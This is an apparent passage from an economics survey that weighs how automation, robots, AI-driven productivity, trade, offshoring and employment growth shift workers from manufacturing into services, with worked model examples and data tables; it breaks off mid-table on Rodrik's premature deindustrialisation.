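Wages are only part of a factory's costs. If they are 30% of the total and the price of materials does not change, a 20% saving in labour lowers total costs by 6%, even if the machines are free. Employment then holds steady only if the elasticity of demand is 3.6, which is far above any recent figure in Bessen's table. Over a century, automation also makes materials cheaper, so Bessen's assumption fits his long histories much better than it fits one car plant buying welding robots. But machines sometimes improve quality or speed up delivery, which can increase sales without a price cut.

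Foreign sales have the opposite effect. Even if home buyers have all the cars they want, a country with a small share of the world market can take customers from its rivals. Suppose an industry sells half its output at home, where *η* is 0.5, and half abroad, where *η* is 3. In the 20% example, its employment now rises by 23%. If its rivals buy the same machines, however, no country gains an advantage and only total world demand matters. With *η* at 0.5, employment then falls by 10.6% everywhere. The early adopter gains jobs because it automates before its rivals, and much of that gain comes from jobs lost in other countries.

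The World Economic Forum's *How Does Using Robots in Manufacturing Impact Employment?* (2020) describes a study in which firms that adopted robots quickly tended to add workers, while employment in their industry fell. The losses were concentrated among slower competitors, so a survey of only the firms with robots would give the misleading impression that robots increase employment across the industry.

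Demand from abroad may have supported employment in the car industry. Bessen's elasticity of 0.15 for 2007 implies that further automation should shrink the American car workforce. But Ferschli (2025), in *Capitalism without Workers?*, a thesis on the car industry, reports that the industry's employment across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has risen steadily since the financial crisis, even as companies installed more robots. Both can be true if carmakers sold more to buyers outside the OECD. The rise also started from a low point during the crisis, and the OECD includes countries such as Mexico and Slovakia, where carmakers have built new plants.

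### Manufacturing in 18 countries, 2004–2019

*Industrial robots and employment change in manufacturing* (Eder, Koller and Mahlberg, 2024) is an accounting exercise covering 17 European countries and the United States. It splits the change in hours worked in manufacturing between 2004 and 2019 into the effects of output, the mix of industries, and labour per unit of output, then divides the change in labour per unit among robots and four other factors. The figures here come from this working paper. The abstract of the journal version (Eder, Koller and Mahlberg, 2025) gives the same overall picture.

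To isolate the effect of robots, the study identified a record for each of nine branches of manufacturing, the most output that any of the countries had achieved with given amounts of labour, robots and other capital. An improvement in the record counts as technical change. If a country falls further behind the record, its labour per unit of output rises, and this counts as a change in efficiency. The robot effect is the labour that a country could save by having more robots per hour of work, with everything else held constant.

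| Country | Hours worked | Output | Technical change | Efficiency | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | +1.2% | +30.8% | −12.2% | −6.5% | −1.2% |
| United States | −5.4% | +21.7% | −13.4% | +5.9% | −10.1% |
| Netherlands | −8.1% | +24.5% | −10.8% | +10.2% | −16.5% |
| Slovakia | +4.8% | +162.1% | −13.5% | −14.3% | −31.8% |
| Hungary | −5.4% | +26.5% | −7.5% | +54.3% | −33.3% |
| Spain | −29.8% | −5.1% | −12.8% | +1.4% | −4.0% |
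| Average of all 18 | −11.8% | +28.0% | −11.7% | +8.4% | −11.1% |

The last four columns show each factor's contribution to hours worked. The contributions multiply, so they do not add up to the total. On average, more schooling reduced hours worked by a further 4.9%, other machinery and buildings by 5.7%, and shifts between branches of manufacturing by 3.5%. Robots and technical change saved about the same amount of labour. Whether a country kept its factory jobs depended on how much its output grew. Robots saved almost a third of Slovakia's labour, yet hours worked in its factories were higher in 2019 than in 2004 because output more than doubled. Robots saved very little labour in Spain, but output fell and hours worked fell by 30%.

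Eder and colleagues find that robots lowered employment in every country, but their method could hardly have produced any other result. It allows extra robots to raise potential output or leave it unchanged, never to lower it, so when robots per hour increase, the estimated effect on employment can only be zero or negative. The sizes of the effects are more informative than their signs, though some look doubtful too. Hungary went from 0.1 to 3.2 robots per million hours, which the method estimates reduced labour per unit of output by 33%. But Hungary also fell further behind the best performance, which added 54%, so the two effects together raised labour per unit by 3%. Most likely, the robots could have saved a third of the labour, judging by other countries, but did not do so in Hungary. Portugal has the same pattern.

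The results by branch are even harder to trust. Robots per hour worked in textiles and clothing fell by 62% on average, yet the method attributes a 15% reduction in the branch's employment to robots. The decomposition, unlike the simple counts, adjusts for improvements in robot quality, which might explain some of the gap.

Even if the 11.1% average is accurate, it measures only displacement and leaves out the productivity effect. If robots made products cheaper and customers bought more, the extra sales are part of the 28% growth in output, and the method cannot separate them from sales that came from rising incomes. Under Bessen's rule, if prices fell in line with the 11.1% saving, robots on balance lowered employment by 5.7% at *η* = 0.5 and raised it by 6.0% at *η* = 1.5.

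Other data seem to point towards the higher elasticity. *Robots, shoring patterns, and employment* (Dijkstra and Wacker, 2025) covers 15 manufacturing industries in 35 countries over the decade before 2018. Industries that added robots also raised their output, and their employment rose in roughly the same proportion. But equal growth in output and employment would mean that robots saved no labour per unit of output, which is odd. Probably the growth came first, and the growing industries bought more of everything, including robots.

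Eder and colleagues also report that manufacturing's share of employment in the United States fell from 11.7% to 9.9% between 2004 and 2019, while hours worked in the sector fell by only 5.4%. If those hours had stayed at their 2004 level, the share would still have fallen to about 10.4%. So roughly 70% of the decline came from growth in employment outside manufacturing.

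## How faster productivity growth in industry moves workers into services

The own-industry effect cannot explain why employment outside manufacturing grew so much. The usual explanation is that if output per worker rises faster in industry than in services, and people keep wanting both, services need a growing share of the workforce. Automation is one reason output per worker rises faster in industry, so factory robots can raise services' share of employment even if service workers do their jobs as before.

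### Baumol's cost disease

The classic form of the argument comes from William Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), which starts from the role labour plays in different kinds of work. In manufacturing, labour is only a means to the product. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours went into it, so the manufacturer can cut those hours year after year. In teaching or live music, the labour is more or less the product. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and critics and audiences would not welcome an attempt to reduce that time.

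Suppose output per hour rises by 2% a year in manufacturing and stays the same in teaching. Pay has to rise at about the same rate in both, or teachers would leave for the factories. An hour of factory work then costs 2% more each year but produces 2% more goods, so the labour cost of an air conditioner stays the same. A lesson still takes as much of a teacher's time, so its labour cost rises with pay and is 49% higher after 20 years. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

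How many workers move depends on how buyers respond. If they spend a constant proportion of their money on each product, each sector keeps its share of workers, and people buy fewer lessons for every air conditioner. If they keep buying lessons and air conditioners in a fixed ratio, teaching takes a growing share of the workforce, and manufacturing's share falls towards zero. Baumol expected shops and universities to keep their customers, and theatres, fine restaurants and makers of hand-worked furniture to lose many of theirs. He also predicted that manufacturing might employ an ever smaller share of the labour force.

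Baumol also concluded that economic growth slows as workers move into services. In his model, when the ratio of the two sectors' outputs is fixed, the economy grows at manufacturing's rate of productivity growth multiplied by manufacturing's share of workers. If manufacturing productivity grows 2% a year, the economy grows 0.6% a year when 30% of workers are in manufacturing and 0.4% when 20% are.

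Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, tested these claims on American industries between 1948 and 2001. In technologically stagnant industries, prices rose and real output fell relative to other industries. Outside manufacturing, industries with faster technical progress tended to have slower growth in hours and employment. Manufacturing may differ because one factory product can often replace another, as cheap word processors replaced typewriters, and the improving industry then gains workers. Nordhaus found that the growing share of stagnant industries lowered overall productivity growth. An OECD working paper, *Can productivity still grow in service‑based economies?*, describes this drag across member countries as moderate but persistent.

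### The Ngai–Pissarides model

Baumol's argument covers two cases, constant spending and constant proportions. In *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth* (2004), Rachel Ngai and Christopher Pissarides use a single number to cover every case in between. Their model allows any number of sectors, but two are enough to show the mechanism. *A* is a sector's total factor productivity (its output from a given amount of labour and capital), with subscript *i* for industry and *s* for services.

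Labour and capital move freely, so they cost the same in both sectors. The two sectors differ only in productivity, so relative prices mirror relative productivity:

*p*ₛ/*p*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ/*A*ₛ

Demand depends on ε, the elasticity of substitution. It measures the percentage by which people shift their purchases towards industrial goods when services become 1% dearer relative to those goods. The ratio of quantities bought is therefore proportional to (*p*ₛ/*p*ᵢ)^(−ε). Multiplying it by the price ratio gives the ratio of spending, which is proportional to (*A*ᵢ/*A*ₛ)^(1−ε). Each worker brings in the same revenue in either sector, so employment, *L*, is divided in the same way as spending:

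*L*ₛ/*L*ᵢ ∝ (*A*ᵢ/*A*ₛ)^(1−ε)

Writing *g* for a sector's yearly productivity growth, the ratio of service to industrial employment grows each year by

(1 − ε)(*g*ᵢ − *g*ₛ)

The formula resembles Bessen's rule for a single industry, with the elasticity of substitution between sectors (ε) in place of the elasticity of demand for one product. When ε is below 1, people cannot easily replace a haircut or a hospital stay with more appliances, so workers move towards the sector with slower productivity growth. Employment shares do not change when ε equals 1.

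Suppose an economy has 30% of its workers in industry and 70% in services. Productivity grows by 3% a year in industry and 1% in services, and the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors' output, ε, is 0.3. The ratio of service to industrial workers starts at 2.33 and grows by 0.7 × 2% = 1.4% a year. After 20 years it is 3.09, and industry's share has fallen to 24.5%. If the two growth rates were swapped, as might happen if AI raised productivity quickly in offices and slowly on building sites, industry's share would rise to 36.2% over the same period.

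| ε | Industry's share after 20 years: productivity growth 3% in industry, 1% in services | Industry's share after 20 years: productivity growth 1% in industry, 3% in services |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 22.3% | 39.0% |
| 0.3 | 24.5% | 36.2% |
| 1 (constant spending) | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 1.5 | 34.4% | 26.0% |

In the main example, industry produces 49% more goods after 20 years, and services produce 32% more. The relative price of services rises by 49%, so their share of spending grows even though their share of real output falls. Nordhaus found the same combination.

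In the model, everyone earns the same wage, and changing sector takes no time or money. The net movement is 5.5 workers in every 100 over 20 years, few enough for retirements and new entrants to cover. Ngai and Pissarides assume full employment, so their result is not evidence that automation causes no job losses.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much robots contributed. Eder and colleagues estimate that robots saved 11.1% of manufacturing labour over 15 years. If all of industry had the same saving and services had none, ε = 0.3 would imply a fall in industry's employment share from 30% to 28.3%. This 1.7-point fall is probably an overestimate, because construction and mining use few robots and the calculation treats robots as free. On these numbers, robots matter but account for a minor part of a 5.5-point decline.

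### Capital goods and the shape of the decline

Industry also makes capital goods, such as machines and buildings, and Ngai and Pissarides show that the formula does not apply to the workers who make them. Along the steady growth path of their model, the economy invests a constant proportion of its output, so a constant proportion of workers makes capital goods. If 10 of the 30 industrial workers in the example make capital goods, industry's share falls to 26.0% after 20 years instead of 24.5%, and it can never fall below 10%.

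Ngai and Pissarides disagree with Baumol about growth. Baumol left capital out of his model to simplify his exposition. When capital is included, output per person eventually grows at a constant rate, provided that output is measured in manufactured goods and households' savings respond to interest rates in a particular way. Services become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, so growth is slower when measured with a price index that gives services their proper weight. Ngai and Pissarides found the two measures almost indistinguishable on a graph of American incomes since 1929.

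Sectors also differ in how much machinery they use. When capital per worker rises throughout the economy, costs fall more in the sector that uses more machinery, and with ε below 1 that sector loses workers. If capital's share of income is ten points higher in industry than in services and capital per worker grows by 2% a year, the employment ratio grows 0.14 percentage points a year faster. In the example, industry's share ends at 24.0% instead of 24.5%. Cheaper machines can therefore move workers into services even when technical progress is equally fast in every sector.

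Adding agriculture to the model produces the hump in industry's share that most countries have experienced. Workers leave farms because productivity grows fastest there, and at first industry gains more workers from farms than it loses to services. Once few farmers are left, it loses more than it gains. But the hump is low. If 60% of workers start in farming, 15% in industry and 25% in services, and productivity grows by 4%, 2.5% and 1% a year respectively, industry's share peaks at 16.2%. Changing ε alters the date of the peak but not its height, as long as ε stays below 1. Industry's share peaked at more than 40% in Belgium and Britain, so relative productivity growth in a closed economy probably cannot explain those peaks by itself.

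### Richer people buy more services

In the model above, a household whose income doubles buys twice as much of everything. As real households get richer, they spend a smaller share of their budget on food and a larger share on schooling, travel and care. This income effect can move workers into services even if productivity grows equally fast in every sector.

In 2001, Piyabha Kongsamut, Sergio Rebelo and Danyang Xie built a well-known model in which households need a minimum amount of some goods before they spend freely on others, so their pattern of spending changes as incomes rise. In the model, the economy as a whole can grow steadily during these shifts only if the numbers describing people's tastes match those describing production technology. Ngai and Pissarides object to this condition because there is no reason why the amount of food people need should depend on how productive farms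 and factories are.

A demand system by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, from 2021, avoids that coincidence. It keeps a separate income elasticity for each sector alongside a single elasticity of substitution. Liu (2024), in *Generative AI*, a World Bank working paper, uses the same system. Write μ for the income elasticity parameter of each sector and *g*ᵧ for the growth of real income. The ratio of service to industrial employment then grows each year by

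(1 − ε)(*g*ᵢ − *g*ₛ) + (μₛ − μᵢ)*g*ᵧ

Suppose μ is 0.4 higher for services than for industry and real income grows by 1.6% a year, the employment-weighted average of the two sectors' productivity growth rates. In the ε = 0.3 example, industry's share then falls to 22.2% instead of 24.5%. With no income effect and ε = 0, it falls to 22.3%, so it would be hard to distinguish these two very different accounts of how people spend their money using employment shares alone. If the two sectors' productivity growth rates are swapped, income grows by about 2.4% a year and the income effect offsets most of the price effect, so industry's share rises to only 32% instead of 36%.

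Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri estimated their demand system from household surveys and national data, and attributed most of the movement between sectors within countries to income. Ngai and Pissarides favour an explanation based on prices. They cite a 1983 study by Irving Kravis, Alan Heston and Robert Summers, in which the division of spending between sectors changed far more than the division of real quantities. If income were the main cause and prices stayed constant, the two would change together. They also cite a cross-country comparison in which demand for services grew only in proportion to income. But in American household data reproduced by Liu, the income elasticity is 0.4–0.5 for food and 1.6–1.9 for education, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based only on prices.

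Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of a service. A restaurant meal counts as a service when consumers buy it, but farmers and food factories produce some of its value. Berthold Herrendorf, Richard Rogerson and Ákos Valentinyi (2013) compared two ways of classifying economic activity in the United States. Income effects dominated when they classified what consumers buy, and price effects mattered more when they classified the industries that produce the value. Employment shares are also measured by industry, so the second result, which favours price effects, is more relevant to how workers move.

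The split between price and income effects also depends on the gap in productivity growth between the sectors. In Liu's simulation, productivity grows 4% a year in manufacturing and 1% in low-skill services, and real income rises fifteenfold over a century. By the formula, prices account for about 58% of the movement from manufacturing into low-skill services and income for 42%. If the gap were one percentage point instead of three and income grew by the same amount, income would account for 68%.

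Gan (2026), in *Whose Households?*, casts doubt on whether a country's own households are behind most of the rise of services. The service sector also includes firms that work for exporters, such as some logistics firms. Gan traced the value added by market services (excluding public administration, health and education) to its final buyers in 76 economies between 1995 and 2022. The share supported by domestic households fell in 61 of them. In 2018, market services made up about the same share of output in China (41%) and India (40%), but domestic households supported 42% of them in China and 58% in India.

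In Gan's accounting, a median of 73% of the rise in the service share comes from changes in the mix of inputs firms use and in the mix of industries that supply investors and foreign buyers. This does not rule out the price mechanism, since firms also spend more on services such as accounting and haulage when their relative prices rise. It fits less well with simple versions of the income effect, although Gan also finds that the service content of household purchases rises with income, and by more than the service share suggests. These figures are for output, and the split for employment may differ.

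### When industry can export

Liu's model also covers a country that trades but is too small to affect world prices. Suppose a worker there can make goods worth €100 a day in either manufacturing or farming. Productivity in manufacturing then rises by 20%, while the world price of manufactured goods stays the same. A manufacturing worker now makes goods worth €120 a day, so manufacturers can outbid farmers for labour. Manufacturing's share of employment rises, and the country exports the extra goods and imports more food. This is the opposite of the effect on employment in the closed model, where the country must consume what it makes, even though consumers and ε are the same in both cases.

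A country as large as the United States or China moves world prices, so part of the closed-economy effect still applies. Liu simulates a large economy whose net exports of high-skill services grow every year. After a century, those services employ 12.1% of its workers, compared with about 7% without trade, and manufacturing peaks slightly earlier and lower. If factories in every country become more productive together, the export advantage disappears and the closed-economy model applies again. Panel data across countries can therefore show industrial jobs holding up where productivity grew fastest, even while automation lowers industry's share of jobs worldwide.

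Liu's model of a small country gives extreme results because it assumes that shipping goods costs nothing. If the world price of a product falls and domestic productivity doesn't keep up, the country stops producing it completely. In the worst case, AI makes high-skill services and then manufactures cheaper on world markets, and a country that is slow to adopt AI keeps only farming and low-skill services. In practice, transport costs and differences between products would considerably reduce these losses.

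*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the OECD and Harvard, uses a less drastic model with many countries and industries. In the model, AI raises annual growth in real income per person by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points, depending on the country. Countries that adopt AI slowly gain from cheaper imports but become less competitive in the industries where AI matters most.

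### AI and the drag on growth

Productivity usually grows faster in industry than in services, but AI could reverse this, because most of the tasks it can now help with are in services. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects the effect for 65 American industries. In its projections, AI adds up to 0.9 percentage points to yearly growth in total factor productivity over the next decade. The gains are largest in knowledge-intensive services, such as finance and software, and smallest where work is mostly manual.

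Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2025), in slides for *Miracle or Myth?*, an earlier version of the work, estimate an industry's productivity gain from AI by multiplying the gain on each task, which they assume is 30%, by the share of tasks AI can help with and the share of firms that use it. If AI can help with half the tasks and 40% of firms use it, the industry's productivity rises 6% over ten years. Their *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"* bases the 30% on seven studies of customer service, writing, consulting and coding. All seven used AI tools from 2020 to 2023, which were much weaker than today's, so 30% is probably too low.

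Even so, the gain would have to be much larger to move workers back into industry. If AI raised productivity growth in services from 1% to 2% a year, industry's employment share in the ε = 0.3 example would still fall over 20 years, but to 27.1% instead of 24.5%.

Uneven gains could also slow growth, as Baumol argued, if spending shifts towards whatever AI doesn't improve. Filippucci and colleagues find that this drag stays small if the elasticity of substitution in final demand is large enough, or if labour and capital can move freely between industries. Free movement limits the drag even though the drag comes from workers moving into slow-growing industries, and they explain this in the appendix through prices. If lawyers become more productive and none of them can leave the profession, they produce more advice than people want at the old price, so the price has to fall a long way.

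Suppose ε is 0.3 and productivity rises by 20% more in law than elsewhere. If workers can move, spending on legal services falls by 12% relative to spending on everything else. If they cannot, it falls by 35%, and so does the relative pay of lawyers. Keeping everyone in place would hold employment shares steady, but it would slow growth and make pay much more unequal.

American computer manufacturing shows that the drag can be mild even when productivity growth is extremely uneven. According to the slides, total factor productivity there rose by about 800% between 1995 and 2007, while the industry's share of value added fell only from 2.2% to 1.7%. If productivity in the rest of the economy had not changed, the Ngai–Pissarides formula would give an ε of about 0.9, far above the 0.3 in the example. Trade in computers complicates the calculation, and demand for legal advice may not grow as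 easily as demand for computers did when they became cheaper.

### The World Bank's four-sector model

Liu asks how AI might change the shares of workers in agriculture, manufacturing, high-skill services and low-skill services. High-skill services are finance, information technology and professional services. Low-skill services are everything else, including hospitals, schools, construction and utilities. Official figures count construction and utilities as industry, so Liu's shares are not directly comparable with official figures for industry and services.

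In Liu's model without AI, high-skill services grow from 1% of employment to a peak of 8% after 60 years, then slip to 7% after a century. Low-skill services end up with 83%. When Liu raises yearly productivity growth in high-skill services from 2% to 3%, their share of employment reaches a lower peak, earlier and at a lower level of income. It is about 4.5% after a century by Liu's equations. She calls this early peak and decline "premature de-professionalization", by analogy with the early loss of factory jobs in poor countries.

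| Scenario | What AI changes | Real income after 100 years, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| High-skill services only | Their productivity growth rises by 50% | +2.4% |
| All sectors | Productivity growth rises by 50% in high-skill services, 40% in low-skill services, 10% in manufacturing and 5% in agriculture | +19% |
| All sectors and new products | As above, and people want more high-skill services and switch more easily between sectors | +28% |

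Nearly all the extra income in the all-sector scenario comes from productivity gains outside high-skill services. By then most people work in low-skill services, so faster work by nurses and shop assistants raises average income more than faster work by analysts. In every scenario, high-skill services eventually lose employment share.

That last prediction is less reliable than it looks, because only households buy anything in the model. Liu acknowledges that this may understate demand for high-skill services, many of which are sold to businesses. Gan's figures suggest that the omission is large, since investment and exports support a median of 39% of value added in market services. High-skill services already employ about 20% of US workers, while their share peaks at 8% in Liu's baseline. Liu attributes part of the difference to exports.

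Both groups of economists also assume full employment. Liu's model has a fixed supply of labour that is always employed, and the OECD models hold the ratio of employed people to population constant. *Structural economic change under the digital transformation* (2026) has a more realistic labour market, in which workers move between sectors slowly and with difficulty. In that model, better digital technology can benefit the economy as a whole while some sectors still have difficulty adjusting.

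## Other causes of a falling industrial share

Industry's employment share can fall without automation. A country can import goods instead of making them, and manufacturers can outsource services such as cleaning and accounting. The share can also fall when people without jobs take service jobs, such as in shops or hospitals, or when a housing bust reduces construction employment.

### Trade and offshoring

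Trade can also lower industry's share of employment, because a country that imports manufactured goods needs fewer people to make them. The largest recent change of this kind was the rise of China, which joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. In *Trade, global outsourcing and (de)industrialisation, 1995−2019*, a study of 76 countries, former WTO chief statistician Escaith (2026) finds that China's share of the world's manufacturing output at constant prices rose from 9.7% in 1995 to 36.1% in 2019, while the rich countries' share fell from 72.1% to 44.4%. The table gives manufacturing's share of employment by region, as a simple average of the countries in each.

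| Region | 1995 | 2007 | 2010 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU members from before 2004 | 21.2% | 17.1% | 14.8% | 14.0% |
| Newer EU members | 23.5% | 21.9% | 19.4% | 20.8% |
| United States and Canada | 15.3% | 11.8% | 10.7% | 10.3% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 15.2% | 14.7% | 13.7% | 12.7% |
| South Asia | 10.1% | 12.1% | 11.7% | 12.9% |
| China | 18.4% | 20.1% | 21.0% | 21.5% |

Trade is only one possible cause of a falling industrial share. To isolate its effect, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson in 2013 compared American local labour markets whose industries faced a steep rise in Chinese imports with others whose industries did not. They attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to the imports. Because this estimate comes from comparing areas, it leaves out gains spread across the whole country, such as cheaper parts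 for every manufacturer.

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus People*, followed the same shock to 2019. After 2010, total employment in the exposed places more than recovered, although the proportion of adults in work stayed low. The new jobs were outside manufacturing, where employment kept shrinking, so industry's share of employment fell even in places that had regained every lost job.

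The timing also fits. Manufacturing's share of US employment fell from 14.2% in 2000 to 9.2% in 2019, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Old jobs, new jobs*. In Escaith's figures, the United States and Canada had lost 4.6 of the 5.0 points they lost in total by 2010. The timing fits robots less well, since robot density in the world's factories doubled in the seven years to 2023, while industry's share of US employment barely moved.

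Offshoring is trade within a company's own production. Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 workers at home and moves the 300 jobs making parts to a plant abroad. Cheaper parts may let the company cut its prices, sell more and hire more workers at home, but sales would have to rise by 43% to restore the 300 jobs. The World Economic Forum's *What caused the decline of US manufacturing employment in recent decades?* (2019) therefore notes that theory alone cannot determine whether foreign production raises or lowers employment at home. Christoph Boehm and his co-authors, whose research the article summarises, matched American multinationals to their foreign suppliers and concluded that the multinationals played a leading role in the decline of US manufacturing employment.

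Offshoring and automation can have the same effect on a factory's head count but differ in their effect on its value added. Parts that the factory makes with robots still count as its output, whereas the cost of imported parts is subtracted from its value added. Rodrik (2015), in *Premature deindustrialization*, models an economy that makes most of what it consumes and where buyers do not easily replace services with goods. In this model, faster productivity growth in factories lowers manufacturing's share of employment but raises its share of output at constant prices, while a worsening trade balance in manufactures lowers both.

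Technology appears to explain the decline in the United States, because manufacturing's share of employment fell from about a quarter in the 1950s to under a tenth while its share of real output stayed the same. This result is less clear than it could be, however, because much of the growth in real output probably came from computer manufacturing, whose measured productivity rose several times over. In Britain, manufacturing's share of employment fell from a third in the 1970s to just over 10%, and its share of output fell from about a quarter to less than 15%, so trade or a change in demand probably mattered more there.

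Escaith's review shows that earlier estimates for rich countries varied widely. In 1994, Adrian Wood estimated that imports from developing countries destroyed several times as many factory jobs in rich countries as exports created. Robert Rowthorn and Ramana Ramaswamy replied in 1999 that his method exaggerated the effect, and attributed less than a fifth of deindustrialisation to trade between rich and poor countries. Wood counted the workers a rich country would need to make its imports itself. But without the imports, goods would cost more, people would buy fewer of them, and manufacturers would have more reason to automate. Trade plausibly caused a fifth of the decline before the China shock and a quarter during it, so most of the decline had other causes.

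### Contracting-out

The economist Fiona Tregenna has argued that deindustrialisation is often a statistical illusion that appears when factories move jobs such as bookkeeping to outside firms. Escaith tests this idea by counting supplier jobs that depend on factories' purchases as manufacturing jobs. If factories buy €1 billion of accounting a year, and accountancy firms employ ten people per €1 million of sales, this method adds 10,000 jobs to the manufacturing total.

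| Region | Manufacturing jobs, 1995 | Manufacturing jobs, 2019 | With business-service jobs, 1995 | With business-service jobs, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU members from before 2004 | 20.6% | 13.0% | 24.1% | 16.5% |
| Newer EU members | 24.9% | 19.2% | 27.7% | 22.6% |
| United States and Canada | 15.2% | 10.1% | 18.6% | 12.5% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 15.4% | 11.8% | 18.0% | 14.4% |
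| East Asia and the Pacific | 15.7% | 13.2% | 18.0% | 16.3% |

All figures are percentages of total employment. They come from input-output accounts, so the manufacturing columns differ somewhat from those in the earlier table. Among the older EU members, the manufacturing share falls by 7.6 points with or without the suppliers' staff, so contracting-out explains none of the decline. It explains about a tenth of the fall in the newer members and a third in East Asia. In the United States and Canada, the share falls by 6.1 points when the suppliers' staff are included and by 5.1 when they are not.

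Companies had already contracted out a good deal of work before 1995, which these figures leave out. But Sandro Montresor and Giuseppe Vittucci Marzetti studied the G7 countries from 1980 to the mid-1990s and also found a steeper decline when they included suppliers. A more serious weakness is that accountants may have become more productive. If software halved the number of accountants needed for a given job, factories could double the accounting work they sent out without changing the number of accountants counted. The table is good evidence that contracting out did not cause most of the decline, but it is a poor measure of how much work was contracted out.

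Occupation data provide a separate check on whether contracting-out mainly explains the rise of services, because an accountant has the same occupation whether a factory or a contractor employs them. In census records from many countries, service occupations take a growing share of all jobs, and of the jobs within each sector, as countries develop. If contracting-out were the main reason for the rise of services, factories would instead be losing their service occupations, and the total number of people in those occupations would hardly change.

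### More people in work

Services can also grow because more adults take paid work. Duarte and Restuccia (2026), in *Aggregate Employment and the Rise of Services across Time and Countries*, attribute about a third of the rise of services to growing employment on average across countries, and up to half in countries where employment grew steadily. They measure services by the number of service workers per 100 working-age people. In the United States, that number rose from 42 in 1960 to 62 in 2000, while the number with any job rose from 66 to 78, mostly because more women took paid jobs.

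An earlier draft, Duarte and Restuccia (2023), describes the calculation in detail. It covers 56 countries, most of them from about 1960 to 2010. The model combines the price and income effects that move workers into services, and Duarte and Restuccia set its parameters to match US data. They then ran it twice for each country, once with the actual path of employment and once with employment fixed at its starting level. The difference between the two runs is the contribution of employment. On average, each additional employed person per 100 people adds about 0.7 service workers, because a household with more earners is richer and spends more on services.

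| Countries | Change in people with jobs | Change in service workers that the model attributes to it | Actual change in service workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where employment rose (average) | +9 | +7 | +21 |
| Mexico | +19 | +14 | +29 |
| Singapore | +28 | +26 | +35 |
| Where employment fell (average) | −7 | −5 | +10 |

The changes in employment, measured per 100 people of working age, are almost uncorrelated with productivity growth (−0.11) and with a country's initial income (0.02). Ignoring these changes is therefore unlikely to lead researchers to attribute them to machines, though predictions for individual countries may be far off.

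The effect on the employment share is much smaller than a third. Suppose 60 of every 100 adults have jobs, 33 of them in services, which is 55%. If nine more adults find work, 70% of them in services, then services employ 39.3 of 69 workers, or 57%. The number of service jobs has grown by nearly a fifth, but the service share has risen by only two points. Where services already employ more than 70% of workers, the same split among new workers would lower the service share.

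The model also groups farming with industry as "goods", so it gives no separate figure for industry. It takes employment as given, but causation may run the other way. Jobs in shops, schools and care homes have drawn many women into paid work, and families with two earners buy the childcare and meals that they used to provide themselves. If causation does run that way, the one-third partly measures the effect of growing services on employment. Duarte and Restuccia think one-third is too low, because in many countries employment fell and later recovered, so comparing only the first and last years misses part of the movement.

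### Recessions and building booms

People can put off buying a car more easily than a visit to the doctor, so factories usually lose a larger share of their sales in a recession than service businesses do. World trade in goods fell by 24% in 2009. Between 2007 and 2010, around the financial crisis, manufacturing's share of employment in the older EU members fell by 2.3 percentage points, nearly a third of its fall over 24 years. It fell by only 0.8 points over the next nine years. The newer members lost 2.5 points between 2007 and 2010 and had regained 1.4 by 2019.

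The measured decline therefore depends on the years a study covers. A study of Western Europe covering 2007 to 2010 would find a rapid loss of factory jobs, while one starting in 2010 would find almost no change. But the recession does not explain the whole drop, because industry's share of employment in the older EU members never recovered. Companies that already intended to automate or close a plant may have done so when orders were weak.

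Construction counts as industry, and its share of employment can change quickly. In Spain, it employed about 13% of workers at the height of the housing boom in 2007 and about 6% six years later. That decline alone lowered industry's employment share by about seven points, as much as manufacturing lost in the older EU members in 24 years. During a boom, growth in construction jobs can keep industry's share steady while factories lose workers.

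### Earlier peaks in poorer countries

Poorer countries present a different puzzle, because many began to lose manufacturing share long before they were rich. Rodrik's evidence for this premature deindustrialisation comes from 42 countries between the late 1940s and the early 2010s. He estimated this equation, where *m* is manufacturing's share of employment (or output) in country *i* and year *t*, *N* is population and *y* is income per person:

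*m*ᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁ ln *N*ᵢₜ + β₂ (ln *N*ᵢₜ)² + β₃ ln *y*ᵢₜ + β₄ (ln *y*ᵢₜ)² + *D*ᵢ + *P*ₜ + *e*ᵢₜ

*D*ᵢ is a constant for each country, which absorbs lasting features such as geography. *P*ₜ is a constant for each period, and *e*ᵢₜ is the error. Rodrik estimated β₃ at 0.321 and β₄ at −0.018. Because β₃ is positive and β₄ is negative, the share rises with income and then falls, peaking where ln *y* equals −β₃/(2β₄). The peak is a little under 20%, at an income of about $6,000 in 1990 prices, but rounding β₄ to three decimal places can move that income anywhere between $5,900 and $9,600.

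Rodrik's period constants show that the curve has moved down. At the same income and population, manufacturing's employment share was lower than in the 1950s by 2.9 percentage points in the 1960s, 6.6 in the 1980s and 11.7 after 2000. To find out whether the peak had also moved, Rodrik replaced the period constants with separate income terms for the years after 1990.

| Period | Peak employment share | Income at that peak | Peak output share (constant prices) | Income at that peak |
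|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1990 | 21.5% | $11,048 | 27.9% | $47,099 |
| After 1990 | 18.9% | $4,273 | 24.1% | $20,537 |

Since 1990, manufacturing's share of employment has peaked at less than 40% of the income at which it peaked before. The 95% confidence intervals for the two incomes are far apart ($8,785–14,017 before 1990 and $3,831–4,735 since, in 1990 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries). The intervals for output overlap, so the evidence for a peak at lower incomes is much stronger for jobs than for production. The Center for Global Development's *Premature De-industrialization* (2014) makes the same argument with a chart of employment in industry as a whole.

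### Rodrik's case for trade

Rodrik's best evidence on causes comes from his period constants for separate groups of countries. The table shows the gap after 2000 in percentage points, relative to the 1950s (the 1960s for Africa). Asterisks mark gaps that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Group | Employment share | Output share (constant prices) |
|---|---|---|
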